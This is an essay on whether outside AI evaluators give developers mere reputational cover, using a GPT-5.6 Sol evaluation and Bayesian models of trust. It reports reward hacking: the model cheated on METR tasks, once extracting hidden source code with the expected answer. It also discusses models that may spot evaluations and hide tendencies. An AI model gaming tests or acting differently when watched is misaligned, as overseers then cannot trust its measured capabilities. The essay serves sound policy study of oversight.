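# Are third-party AI evaluators useful if they mainly lend credibility to developers?

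## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what is their work for?

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models, or examines the safety practices behind them, without belonging to the company that built them. Most of this work concerns Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the few other companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies run safety tests before they release a model, but they have reasons to judge their own models leniently, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. Evaluators offer a second opinion on questions such as whether a model could break into a computer network, work for hours towards a goal that nobody intended, or help someone make a biological weapon.

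The law mostly doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access to their systems, so developers choose whom to invite. Critics say that under this arrangement, the evaluators' work mainly makes developers look responsible. Defenders answer that the work informs governments and improves the methods for measuring AI, even when evaluators cannot make a company do anything.

### The organisations

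The best-known evaluators began as nonprofits, each focused on a particular danger. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues an aim of its own and hides it from the people in charge. SecureBio tests how much a model could help someone misuse biology. The chair of the AI Evaluator Forum comes from Transluce, a research nonprofit. The forum is an industry group whose members wrote AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

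Some evaluators are businesses. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack. Vals AI scores models on tasks from professions such as law and finance. The consulting firm Accenture, which owns the British AI company Faculty, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's.

Governments have their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new models for hacking ability, for sabotage and for how easily people can monitor them. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce directed CAISI in June 2025 to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Ministers presumably listen to a government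 institute sooner than to a nonprofit. But UK AISI has gained access to unreleased models much as the nonprofits do, as a partner to which the developer gives early access.

### One evaluation from start to finish

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, is a good example because OpenAI and two of the evaluators each published accounts of the testing.

Outside testing begins with an invitation from the developer and a contract. OpenAI described its usual terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator, in money or free use of its models, and payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators, including METR, decline the money. Evaluators may use their findings for non-commercial research, but only if OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. In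 the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, "Confidential Information" covers everything an unreleased model produces and the evaluator's own work product from testing it, so until the model is released, the evaluator can say publicly only what OpenAI allows.

Secrecy also affects how evaluators organise themselves. METR lets only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer built it, and they refer to it only by a codename (METR, 2026).

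For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. An API lets outside software send requests to a model without the evaluator holding the model. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI provided a guide to setting up its coding software, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. SecureBio received several successive versions of the model with OpenAI's filters for hazardous biology switched off. Developers remove safeguards for testing because a refusal hides information the model could provide, and a determined attacker may find a way past it.

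The evaluator METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

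METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks and would not allow full automation of AI research. It also judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" level of self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of capability. METR based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The finding that matters most to an outside reader therefore rested partly on the developer's own numbers, as METR acknowledged.

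SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes testing the model on biology with four sets of difficult questions, three sets of multi-step tasks, and open-ended probing by staff trained in virology and related fields. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, the model scored 68%, about nine points above its predecessor. A version without safeguards also reliably found a way to get a genetic sequence past a commercial screening program, though the method was already known and would be awkward for a criminal to use. The version intended for launch refused that task outright.

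Three more evaluators tested the same model. Irregular gave it 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and it solved 19. In UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, it completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the previous model. Apollo Research found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models. In Apollo's tests, 16% of the model's samples mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This could mean that the model recognized evaluations less often or that it was less likely to mention the ones it recognized.

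After testing, the evaluator writes a draft and the developer reads it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions about risk alone, and that OpenAI did not cause it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight". SecureBio's published working rules are stricter. They let developers point out confidential business information in a draft, but do not let them remove results to hide a poor performance.

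Evaluators' findings end up in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, has a short passage on each evaluator's work. The passage on METR is labelled "OpenAI's summary" and links to the full report. It includes METR's main caveat, that the cheating had spoiled the measurement, but leaves out the three figures and METR's warning about oversight. It also adds OpenAI's own explanation, that the behaviour may reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model persistent. Anyone who reads only the card gets METR's verdict in OpenAI's words. Avoiding this problem is one reason SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's.

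### Evaluation, review, investigation, audit

The GPT-5.6 Sol example involved only evaluations in the narrow sense, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes these from an "assessment", a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. A test result holds for the conditions of the test. In a UK AISI hacking exercise that OpenAI cites, letting the model process and write ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit tested. A low score in such a test may therefore be due more to a tight text limit than to a weak model.

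In a review of a risk report, the evaluator checks whether the evidence supports the developer's written argument that the risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) published a review in March. A second review, in May, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026), which had also seen non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The weakness was in the reasoning, so a test score could not have revealed it.

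Reviews also make sense where outsiders lack the means to run the experiment. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so before releasing them the company retrained them to be as dangerous as it could, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for that, so OpenAI asked evaluators to criticise its methods and results instead. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own association, allows for both kinds of work. It says outside assessors may confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

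An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong, such as an AI agent acting against its users' intentions. The investigator wants to know why it happened and whether the same tendency will show up elsewhere. This work is newer. A July 2026 proposal in METR's *Updates* covers which questions an outside investigation should answer, what access it might need, and how investigators should share their findings.

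An audit requires more than any of these. In the familiar model, the financial audit, a body with defined access and duties checks a company against a set standard and reports the result to people who rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI version as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor it describes examines the whole organisation, including models that only the company's own staff use, and chooses the criteria instead of accepting the company's.

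Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next level, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

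When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it took some comfort in how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A better-behaved successor might worry METR more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. Telling real improvement from concealment requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, and METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test cannot provide that access.

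UK AISI also considers the science too young for independent evaluations, including its own, to certify a system as safe, but it values them as a check on companies' claims and as a way to encourage better safety work. Public statements are often less cautious. NPR reported that executives of six developers had signed a document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which makes the two sound interchangeable.

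### How the field began

Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She told TIME in 2024 that she had wanted a neutral third party to develop tests for AI, and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside the company. She set up ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Her group first asked whether a model could earn money, rent computers, and copy itself across the internet without help.

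In early 2023, ARC Evals ran pilot tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The testers could not retrain GPT-4 for specific tasks and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged these limits in the system card and said that a reliable judgement would require both retraining and testing the released version. ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit, renamed METR, in December 2023. A few months later, its policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready."

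In 2024 METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not provided meaningful oversight. Many people who followed AI safety had believed that it was auditing the big developers. Its tests had been informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. METR also said that its first priority was the science of evaluation, which it could pursue without being an auditor.

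In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that AI companies talked about outside evaluation but hardly used it. As far as he could tell from public information, METR had received no special access since the first half of 2023, and the only recent case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing with UK AISI. He also objected to passing off red-teaming as evaluation. He said an expert doing red-teaming might spend ten hours trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model, whereas an evaluator brings tests that took something like 10,000 hours to build. He had overlooked some outside testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and corrected the post when a reader pointed it out. METR admitted that it was short of staff but thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

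METR's own records fit his account. The list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. After that, METR had published eleven more reports in partnership with a developer by September 2026, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The complaint that companies hardly use outside evaluators is now outdated, and the current issue is the terms on which they use them.

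### Three claims that travel together

Arguments about those terms usually conflate three claims. The first is that evaluators have little leverage, meaning little power to make a developer change, delay or stop something it would otherwise do. The second is that evaluators lend developers credibility. The third, which defenders add, is that the evaluators' work is useful anyway. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others.

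METR published reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two Chinese models it tested without the company's involvement. METR had no leverage over DeepSeek, and DeepSeek could claim no credit for openness, but readers could still learn something from the results about how capable the models were. Evaluators can also have leverage without being useful. A government could give them the power to block a release, but if their tests measured the wrong thing, they would block harmless models and allow dangerous ones.

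Some of the credibility that evaluators lend is deserved. METR could not force Anthropic to act on the May 2026 review. But a developer that shows its reasoning to an outside reviewer, and accepts a published verdict that the reasoning falls short, gives outsiders some reason to trust it. Critics object instead to reputational cover, where a developer gains more trust from an evaluator's involvement than the evaluator's findings justify. An evaluator can provide some cover and still do more good than harm. The claim that evaluators *mainly* lend credibility is about proportions, so testing it requires evidence of both the cover they provide and the good they do.

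## Why do critics call evaluators reputational cover, and what do defenders answer?

Some of the harshest critics of evaluators fear the same catastrophes that evaluators study. They belong to a wing of the AI safety movement that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This wing includes the campaign group ControlAI. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for addressing the risk of human extinction, sets out the wing's general complaint in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He argues that most policymakers and ordinary people have never heard that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that most AI policy organisations worry about looking respectable instead of simply telling people about the risk.

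Critics close to ControlAI think that third-party evaluation does harm, that it should get no more funding, and that ending it altogether might be best.

### The case against evaluators

Their argument has seven premises:

1. An evaluation reduces danger only if some rule forces the developer to act on a bad result.
2. No such rule exists, and as far as the critics know, no evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a model.
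3. When experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the companies building it should have to prove that it won't.
4. Evaluators reverse this burden of proof, because they let developers carry on until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous.
5. Evaluators depend on developers, who control access, timing and confidentiality terms, and whose staff often come from the same circles.
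6. Evaluators call themselves independent anyway, so the public takes their involvement, and their silence about extinction, as a sign that the situation isn't urgent.
7. Evaluation draws people and money away from campaigning for binding rules.

The critics conclude that evaluators use donors' and taxpayers' money to do the companies' testing, get almost nothing in return, and in practice help with the companies' public relations.

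A lack of binding rules might make evaluators useless, but it wouldn't make them harmful. To show that evaluators do harm, the critics need their claims about the burden of proof, misplaced trust and diverted effort. Their evidence of misplaced trust is thin. They report an impression that people read evaluators' silence as reassurance, and they count how rarely "extinction" turns up in a web search of evaluators' sites (twice for METR, once for Apollo Research, never for UK AISI). The count shows that evaluators choose mild words, but not what readers infer from them. METR now warns on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems broadly more capable than people, which is much the same danger in calmer language.

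The critics also say that insiders have told them they cannot publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to models. This would be a serious problem if true, but the insiders are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the claim. However, METR openly criticised a report by Anthropic, one of its partners, in a May 2026 review. It is harder to know whether evaluators hold back other criticisms, either milder or more damaging.

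Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing AI can do active harm. They say companies' internal audits easily become safety-washing (using safety work as advertising), while standards written by the industry lack credibility and undermine better efforts. They still prefer external audits to internal ones, as long as the auditors work to credible standards. Miranda Bogen, speaking in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, worries that while nobody has settled what an audit is, companies can point to their "red teaming" or "auditing" as if that were enough, and lawmakers can pass rules that only appear to achieve something. These academics and policy researchers all accept the danger of false confidence, but they want to keep outside scrutiny and fix it. The critics near ControlAI are unusual in thinking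 that the effort should go elsewhere.

### What defenders answer

Defenders can accept nearly everything critics say about evaluators' dependence on developers and still argue that evaluators are useful. Any law that constrains developers needs somebody able to check whether they comply. If competent evaluators already exist, legislators only have to require developers to cooperate with them, which is much easier than building an inspectorate from nothing. On this view, an evaluator that has no leverage today could become part of a future enforcement system.

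I think that is a good answer to the charge of uselessness, but "only" hides some difficulty.

New York City made audits of automated hiring tools compulsory, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could identify only around 20 employers there that had completed and published one. It traced part of the failure to how the law was supposed to bring about change, since companies had to publish audit results but did not have to stop using a biased tool. A law that requires testing therefore also needs to specify what companies must do after a bad result.

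Organisations that have relied on invitations for years may also be poor enforcers. They need staff and habits that companies find agreeable, which could make them less willing to support a tough law. As some sympathetic readers have pointed out, the critics' case would be stronger if it explained this. Part of the answer is that methods can outlast the organisations that developed them. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it wanted to build test procedures that a government, a company's internal team or another outside body could use. A regulator that distrusted METR could still use its tests.

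Other defenders argue that somebody has to do the technical groundwork before regulation, because legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. Legislators could instead create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details, as with medicines, but that takes more political will, and the agency might spend its time on procedure and achieve little. This is a sound reason to study evaluation, but it doesn't show that evaluators have to partner with developers. METR, for example, tested DeepSeek's models without the company's help. Partnerships are easier to justify for work that outsiders cannot do alone, such as testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

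Defenders also dispute the critics' claim that no regulation exists. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks. They also say that evaluators' work helped legislators pass such laws. The critics did overstate the point, but their argument is about rules that force a developer to act on an evaluator's findings, and a law can regulate AI companies without requiring that.

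Supporters of developers' safety frameworks had already faced the charge that half-measures crowd out better ones. They replied that people should accept an improvement, say openly that it is insufficient, and trust themselves to persuade others of that. Campaigners who oppose every partial step because others might mistake it for a full solution will find it hard to build coalitions. This advice works only when the public learns that the step is insufficient. OpenAI left METR's warning about oversight out of its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, so people who read only the card saw the credit without that caveat.

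Finally, defenders complain that critics do not engage adequately with why evaluators might think their work matters. This complaint has some merit, because the critics quote evaluators' own documents at some length but draw on only a small part of their content.

### What evaluators say they are for

The most detailed account is Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). A theory of change explains how an organisation's activity is supposed to produce the result it wants. Apollo uses "auditing" loosely, to cover model testing as well as checks on training plans, security, deployment and governance.

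Apollo expects tests to help in three ways. First, they could directly prevent harm by catching a dangerous model before anyone releases it or connects it to the internet. Second, they help researchers develop methods for making models safe. Without tests, a developer might deploy a model with hidden aims and learn of the mistake only after a disaster, so its safety method would have to work the first time. With good tests, researchers could see a method fail harmlessly and try another. Third, a vivid demonstration, such as a model that hacks better than any human, could persuade officials and the public to demand safety measures or slow AI development.

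Apollo Research gives nine further reasons why outsiders should do some of this work. Staff inside a company may test a model too leniently because they don't want colleagues to blame them for slowing everything down. An outsider who works with several companies can compare their safety cultures and warn regulators about an irresponsible company. Competition and antitrust law limit how much companies' internal teams can share, whereas an outside body can build a test once and use it on every company's models. Apollo also expected external auditors to lobby for regulation, and admitted that these auditors might have a selfish interest in more of it.

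The critics rely on another part of the document, where Apollo lists eight assumptions. The first two are that regulations will require external audits and that they will require action after a worrying result. Apollo concedes that if its assumptions are wrong, auditing may not be "a good marginal investment of talent and time" unless the strategy changes significantly. It adds that audits have little point if nobody acts on the recommendations.

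However, they treat Apollo's forecast as a description of the present. The absence of a law in one year doesn't refute a prediction about later years, although each further year without one counts against it. There is also some tension in Apollo's account, because evaluations need regulation to work but are also supposed to help bring it about. This isn't circular as long as early results can persuade people before anyone is required to act on them. Whether they have persuaded anyone is an empirical question.

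Apollo saw the danger of reputational cover before its critics wrote about it. It listed false confidence among the limits of auditing, along with developers using audits as fig leaves and companies using auditors to escape legal liability. It noted that an auditor with only a few large customers has reason to flatter them, and compared this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It believed that careful communication and better methods could keep the harm small, and that regulators, not companies, should eventually choose the auditors. Critics and defenders mostly agree about how audits come to provide cover, but disagree about how much they provide.

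Critics and defenders also value trust differently. Apollo saw it as a benefit that effective audits might raise public confidence in AI, attract investment and spread the technology more widely. People who want AI development to stop see these effects as harmful, even when the confidence is deserved. Apollo also expected the public to see a company's agreement to an audit as a sign that the technology is potentially dangerous, whereas critics think the public sees it as a sign that somebody competent is dealing with the danger. Both could be right about different audiences, and neither side offers a survey or experiment to settle the question.

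METR relies less on future law. Its earlier mission was to develop scientific methods for assessing catastrophic risks from AI systems' autonomous capabilities, and to enable good decisions about their development. It now aims to discover and publish evidence about capabilities, risks and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It argues that events might move too fast to respond to once the danger is obvious, so the world needs early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing about risk.

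METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are. It aims to be neutral, even boring, and to explain rather than persuade. It hopes to find problems that companies have missed and to make sure that people learn from incidents. It also wants a trusted body of experts to be ready if political interest in AI risk rises sharply. None of these aims requires the power to stop a release now, so the claim that evaluations matter only when rules enforce them does not undermine METR's purpose.

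This account is hard to disprove, because an organisation can always say that its moment has not yet come. A fair test would look for earlier signs, such as officials using METR's findings in a decision.

Some critics also object to evaluators staying neutral. An evaluator might truthfully tell a minister that a model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe, and the minister might relax, then wish two years later that somebody had pushed harder. These critics argue that evaluators would help more by emphasising alarming information. But an evaluator known for selecting alarming results would soon lose the trust that makes people heed its warnings. It is better to report the trend in capabilities along with their current level, so that the minister has some idea of how long "not yet" might last.

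In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht separates what evaluations can teach people about AI systems from whether they make a good foundation for policy, two questions that this debate tends to conflate. Leicht leaves the technical question to others but sees trouble for the policy agenda, partly because evaluators have an odd mix of incentives and associations. The agenda is easier to enact because it places fairly little burden on industry, but critics would say that this light burden is what is wrong with it.

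### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The developer may go ahead if the public has to show that the model is dangerous, but must stop if the developer has to show that the model is safe.

In an invented example, officials believe there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. The available tests would reveal the ability in four out of five models that had it, and they never raise a false alarm. The tests find nothing, which lowers the chance to about 2%. With this same result, the company may release the model under a permissive rule, but not under one that requires a chance below 1%.

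Testing AI for danger doesn't mean that the public should have to prove it dangerous. Drug companies test their products extensively, and they bear the burden of proof because American law forbids them to sell a new drug until the regulator accepts the evidence. The United States tightened its requirements in 1962, after public outrage over a drug disaster, and could do so partly because it had earlier, weaker laws to build on. Defenders of evaluation like this comparison and hope that evaluators can help AI regulation follow the same path faster. The comparison is less reassuring if the critics are right about extinction, because no one would survive to pass a stricter law.

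Evaluators also didn't move the burden of proof. In most countries, people may build a new technology until a law restricts it, and those who want the law have to persuade legislators. Evaluators started work under that default, and not all of them approve of it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even a 1% risk of an AI takeover is very high. She expected most people to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth a risk of 1% or more of destroying civilisation. Her value judgement is close to the critics' own, but she draws a different practical conclusion, that somebody needs to measure the risk and narrow the gap between what companies have internally and what outsiders can oversee.

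The critics have a stronger case about what happens in practice. When a test is inconclusive, the current default favours release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol although METR had no robust measurement of the model's time horizon. METR had other reasons to think the risk was acceptable, but no rule would have stopped OpenAI if METR had lacked them.

Critics also point out that UK AISI and other evaluators admit they cannot certify a system as safe. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that behavioural tests can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, never that it is absent. A developer who had to prove that a system was safe could therefore not do it with clean test results. The critics conclude that if nobody can show that such systems are safe, nobody should build them.

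Defenders answer that a demand for certainty amounts to an immediate pause. A developer would have to rule out, for example, that thieves steal a model's parameters and that better techniques later make the stolen copy catastrophically dangerous, and nobody knows how to do that. The defenders are right that such a strict burden would stop all further development at the frontier, but this doesn't refute people who want a pause. Whether a pause is justified depends on how large the risk is, how much people would lose by waiting, and whether governments could enforce it everywhere.

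A less absolute rule could require a developer to argue that the risk is below a stated level, have an outsider judge the argument, and impose a consequence if the argument fails. The first two parts already exist in some form, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show, but the consequence is missing. If a rule added one, developers would have the burden of proof and reviewers like METR would become more important.

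Critics say evaluation is not worth much until governments ban dangerous capabilities. This suggests it would be worth more after a ban, when somebody would have to recognise those capabilities. Some campaigners avoid the need to recognise capabilities by favouring limits on computing power, which officials can enforce without judging what a model can do. The groundwork evaluators lay is less valuable if such limits are achievable soon than if they aren't.

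The remaining part of the burden-of-proof objection is that reports finding no unacceptable danger may make it easier for officials to leave the present default in place. That could well happen, but it is a claim about how people react to evidence, so it needs separate evidence.

### What has to be weighed

Several of the critics' premises can be checked. Records can show whether any law requires developers to respond to evaluations, whether developers have changed anything because of them, and whether access terms affect what evaluators publish. It is harder, but possible in principle, to find out whether outsiders trust developers more than the findings justify, and what evaluators' staff and donors would otherwise have done.

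Two people could accept every fact about evaluators and still disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable, or who should bear the uncertainty while experts are divided. Someone who thinks only a ban is adequate will see little value in a better test or a stronger safeguard, while someone who expects development to continue whatever campaigners do may value both highly.

A fair balance has three possible benefits on one side:

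- **Better policy:** laws, official decisions or public understanding that improved because of what evaluators found.
- **Better tools:** ways of measuring AI systems that others can use, including future regulators.
- **Fixes at developers:** flaws repaired, safeguards strengthened or claims corrected after an outsider pointed out a problem.

On the other side are two costs:

- **Excess trust:** confidence in developers that goes beyond the evidence, along with any rules or precautions that people drop because of it.
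- **Displaced effort:** work on binding rules, or on other ways of reducing risk, that evaluators' staff and donors would otherwise have supported.

The benefits and harms of third-party evaluators should be judged against a world without them, not a world with strong regulators. Developers would presumably still test their own models and publish flattering system cards, and academics and journalists would still examine models after release. Finding a flaw that the developer would have found anyway therefore adds little to the benefits, and trust that the public would have given to a company's own tests adds little to the harms.

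Critics believe that the AI safety movement put much of its talent and money into evaluation when it could have been warning lawmakers directly. METR's leadership has replied that few of its staff had worked full time on technical safety before joining. Critics answer that organisers and communicators are scarcer than technical researchers. The criticism depends heavily on what these people would otherwise have done, since some might have become campaigners and others might have joined the developers.

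Whether evaluators have been useful so far is also a separate question from whether to fund them now. They could have done more good than harm, while the next donation would do more good at a campaign group. Or they could have achieved little in their early years but built organisations that are now worth funding.

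## When does an outside evaluation justify more trust in a developer?

Trust in a developer is excessive if it is more than the evidence justifies. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is a way to calculate how much trust is justified, at least in a hypothetical example.

Suppose that well-informed readers think a new AI model has a 70% chance of being safe. An evaluator tests the model and publishes a report, which for simplicity is either favourable or unfavourable. Safe models get a favourable report 95% of the time and a false alarm the other 5%. The test misses some dangers, so 20% of unsafe models also get a favourable report.

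Out of 1,000 models like this, 700 are safe, and 665 of those get a favourable report. The other 300 are unsafe, and 60 of them get one as well. That makes 725 favourable reports, of which 665 are about safe models, so a reader who sees a favourable report should be about 92% confident that the model is safe. As a formula:

P(safe | favourable) = (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.92

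If the test were worse, and 60% of unsafe models got a favourable report, trust should rise to only about 79%. The test could be this weak because the evaluator had only a few days, because the model detected the test and behaved well, or because the evaluator was lenient. If the developer names the evaluator in the system card whatever the evaluator finds, and readers learn nothing else, trust should stay at 70%.

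| Share of unsafe models that get a favourable report | Justified trust after a favourable report | Justified trust after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 13% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Evaluator's name appears whatever the result | 70% | (readers never see one) |

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) shows that a seal on a website should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones.

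False alarms weaken a favourable report less than missed dangers do. If the evaluator in the 20% case became so strict that it passed only 60% of safe models, a favourable report would still justify about 88% confidence. This may not reassure developers much, since the false alarms harm them.

Readers who follow Bayes' rule also don't become more trusting on average just because a model was tested. In the 20% case, trust rises to 92% for the models with favourable reports and falls to 13% for the rest, so the average is still 70%. A developer that invites an evaluator to gain trust therefore needs some other reason to expect a gain. It may have private evidence that its model is safe, in which case the invitation itself justifies a little more trust. Or it may expect readers to overrate the test, or expect to be able to withhold unfavourable results.

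### Putting a number on reputational cover

With figures like these, reputational cover is the gap in percentage points between how much trust readers give and how much the evaluation justifies. If readers think an evaluator catches 80% of unsafe models when it really catches 40%, a favourable report will leave them 92% confident that a model is safe when they should be 79% confident. The developer then has 13 points of cover. If the evaluator's name would have appeared whatever it found, readers should be only 70% confident, and the cover is 22 points.

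The gap can also be negative. Someone who dismisses all outside evaluation as public relations stays at 70% after a good test, which is 22 points too low.

An evaluation can give a developer cover without anyone lying. Suppose a model could be unsafe in three unrelated ways: by helping people make biological weapons, by helping them hack, or by escaping its developer's control. If it has a 70% chance of being safe overall, it could have about an 89% chance of being safe in each of these ways. An evaluator runs the better test, but only for biology, and reports a favourable result. Confidence about biology should rise to 97%, but confidence in the model as a whole should rise to only 77%. Readers who hear "independently tested" and raise their confidence in the model to 92% give the developer 15 points of cover, even if the evaluator's report discussed only biology.

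Adding evaluators helps more when they would make different mistakes. Two favourable reports from evaluators who each miss 60% of unsafe models justify about 85% confidence if their errors are unrelated. If both evaluators rely on the same information from the developer and would miss the same models, confidence stays at the 79% justified by one report. Five outside organisations tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but mostly for different dangers, so they widened coverage more than they confirmed one another's results.

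To judge how much trust a test justifies, readers need to know what the evaluator looked for, what access it had, and how likely it was to miss something. Anyone who read only OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had trouble telling whether the test was strong or weak.

### What a missing report should mean

Now suppose that the developer can block publication and releases only the favourable reports. With the weaker test, 155 of the 1,000 models will have no report, and only 35 of those are safe. A reader who knows that a model was evaluated but finds no report should therefore lower their trust to about 23%, the same as if they had read an unfavourable report.

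A reader who doesn't know about the evaluation has no reason to react, so their trust stays at 70%. Because good news raises such readers' trust and bad news never lowers it, their trust averages about 77% across the 1,000 models, even though only 70% of the models are safe and every published report is accurate.

Most real readers are somewhere in between. A missing report should lower their trust more when evaluation is more common. If they know that evaluators test half of all models, but not which half, their trust should fall to 64%. If evaluators test nine models in ten, it should fall to 42%.

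A developer can also hide bad news by asking several evaluators and publishing only the report it likes best. With two honest evaluators of the weaker kind, whose errors are unrelated, 84% of unsafe models will get at least one favourable report. A reader who sees that report and doesn't know about the other will be 79% confident that the model is safe, when the right figure is 73%.

Since around 1980, economists have studied when firms reveal bad news about themselves. Dranove and Jin (2010) review this literature in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The best-known result in this literature, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, is that under certain conditions firms will disclose everything even if no law requires it. The firm with the best product discloses its quality to stand out. Buyers then think less of the firms that have stayed silent, so the second-best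 firm has a reason to disclose, then the third, and so on. Only the worst firm gains nothing by disclosing, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling would make AI developers hurry to publish outside evaluations without being required to, but it depends on strong assumptions. Disclosure has to be free, firms have to know their own quality, and buyers have to understand what they read and be willing to pay for any improvement in quality.

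The assumption about buyers is especially doubtful for catastrophic risk. Someone who pays for a coding assistant bears almost none of the risk that the same model will help a stranger make a weapon, so they have little reason to pay more for a safer model. The pressure to disclose would have to come from governments, employees, investors or the public.

Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to reveal the long-term harm of smoking even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others. A maker that proved its brand was the least harmful would also have reminded smokers that all cigarettes are dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer that showed its model was relatively safe could draw attention to the risks of AI models in general.

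Unravelling also breaks down when buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has anything to disclose, because firms with bad news can keep quiet and pass for firms that never ran a test. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) attributes this result to Ronald Dye (1985). The situation in AI, where evaluators work under non-disclosure agreements, is similar.

People may be worse at interpreting silence than these theories assume. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), some players in a simple game had private information and chose whether to show it to others. These players showed good news and hid bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback about what it had concealed. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback.

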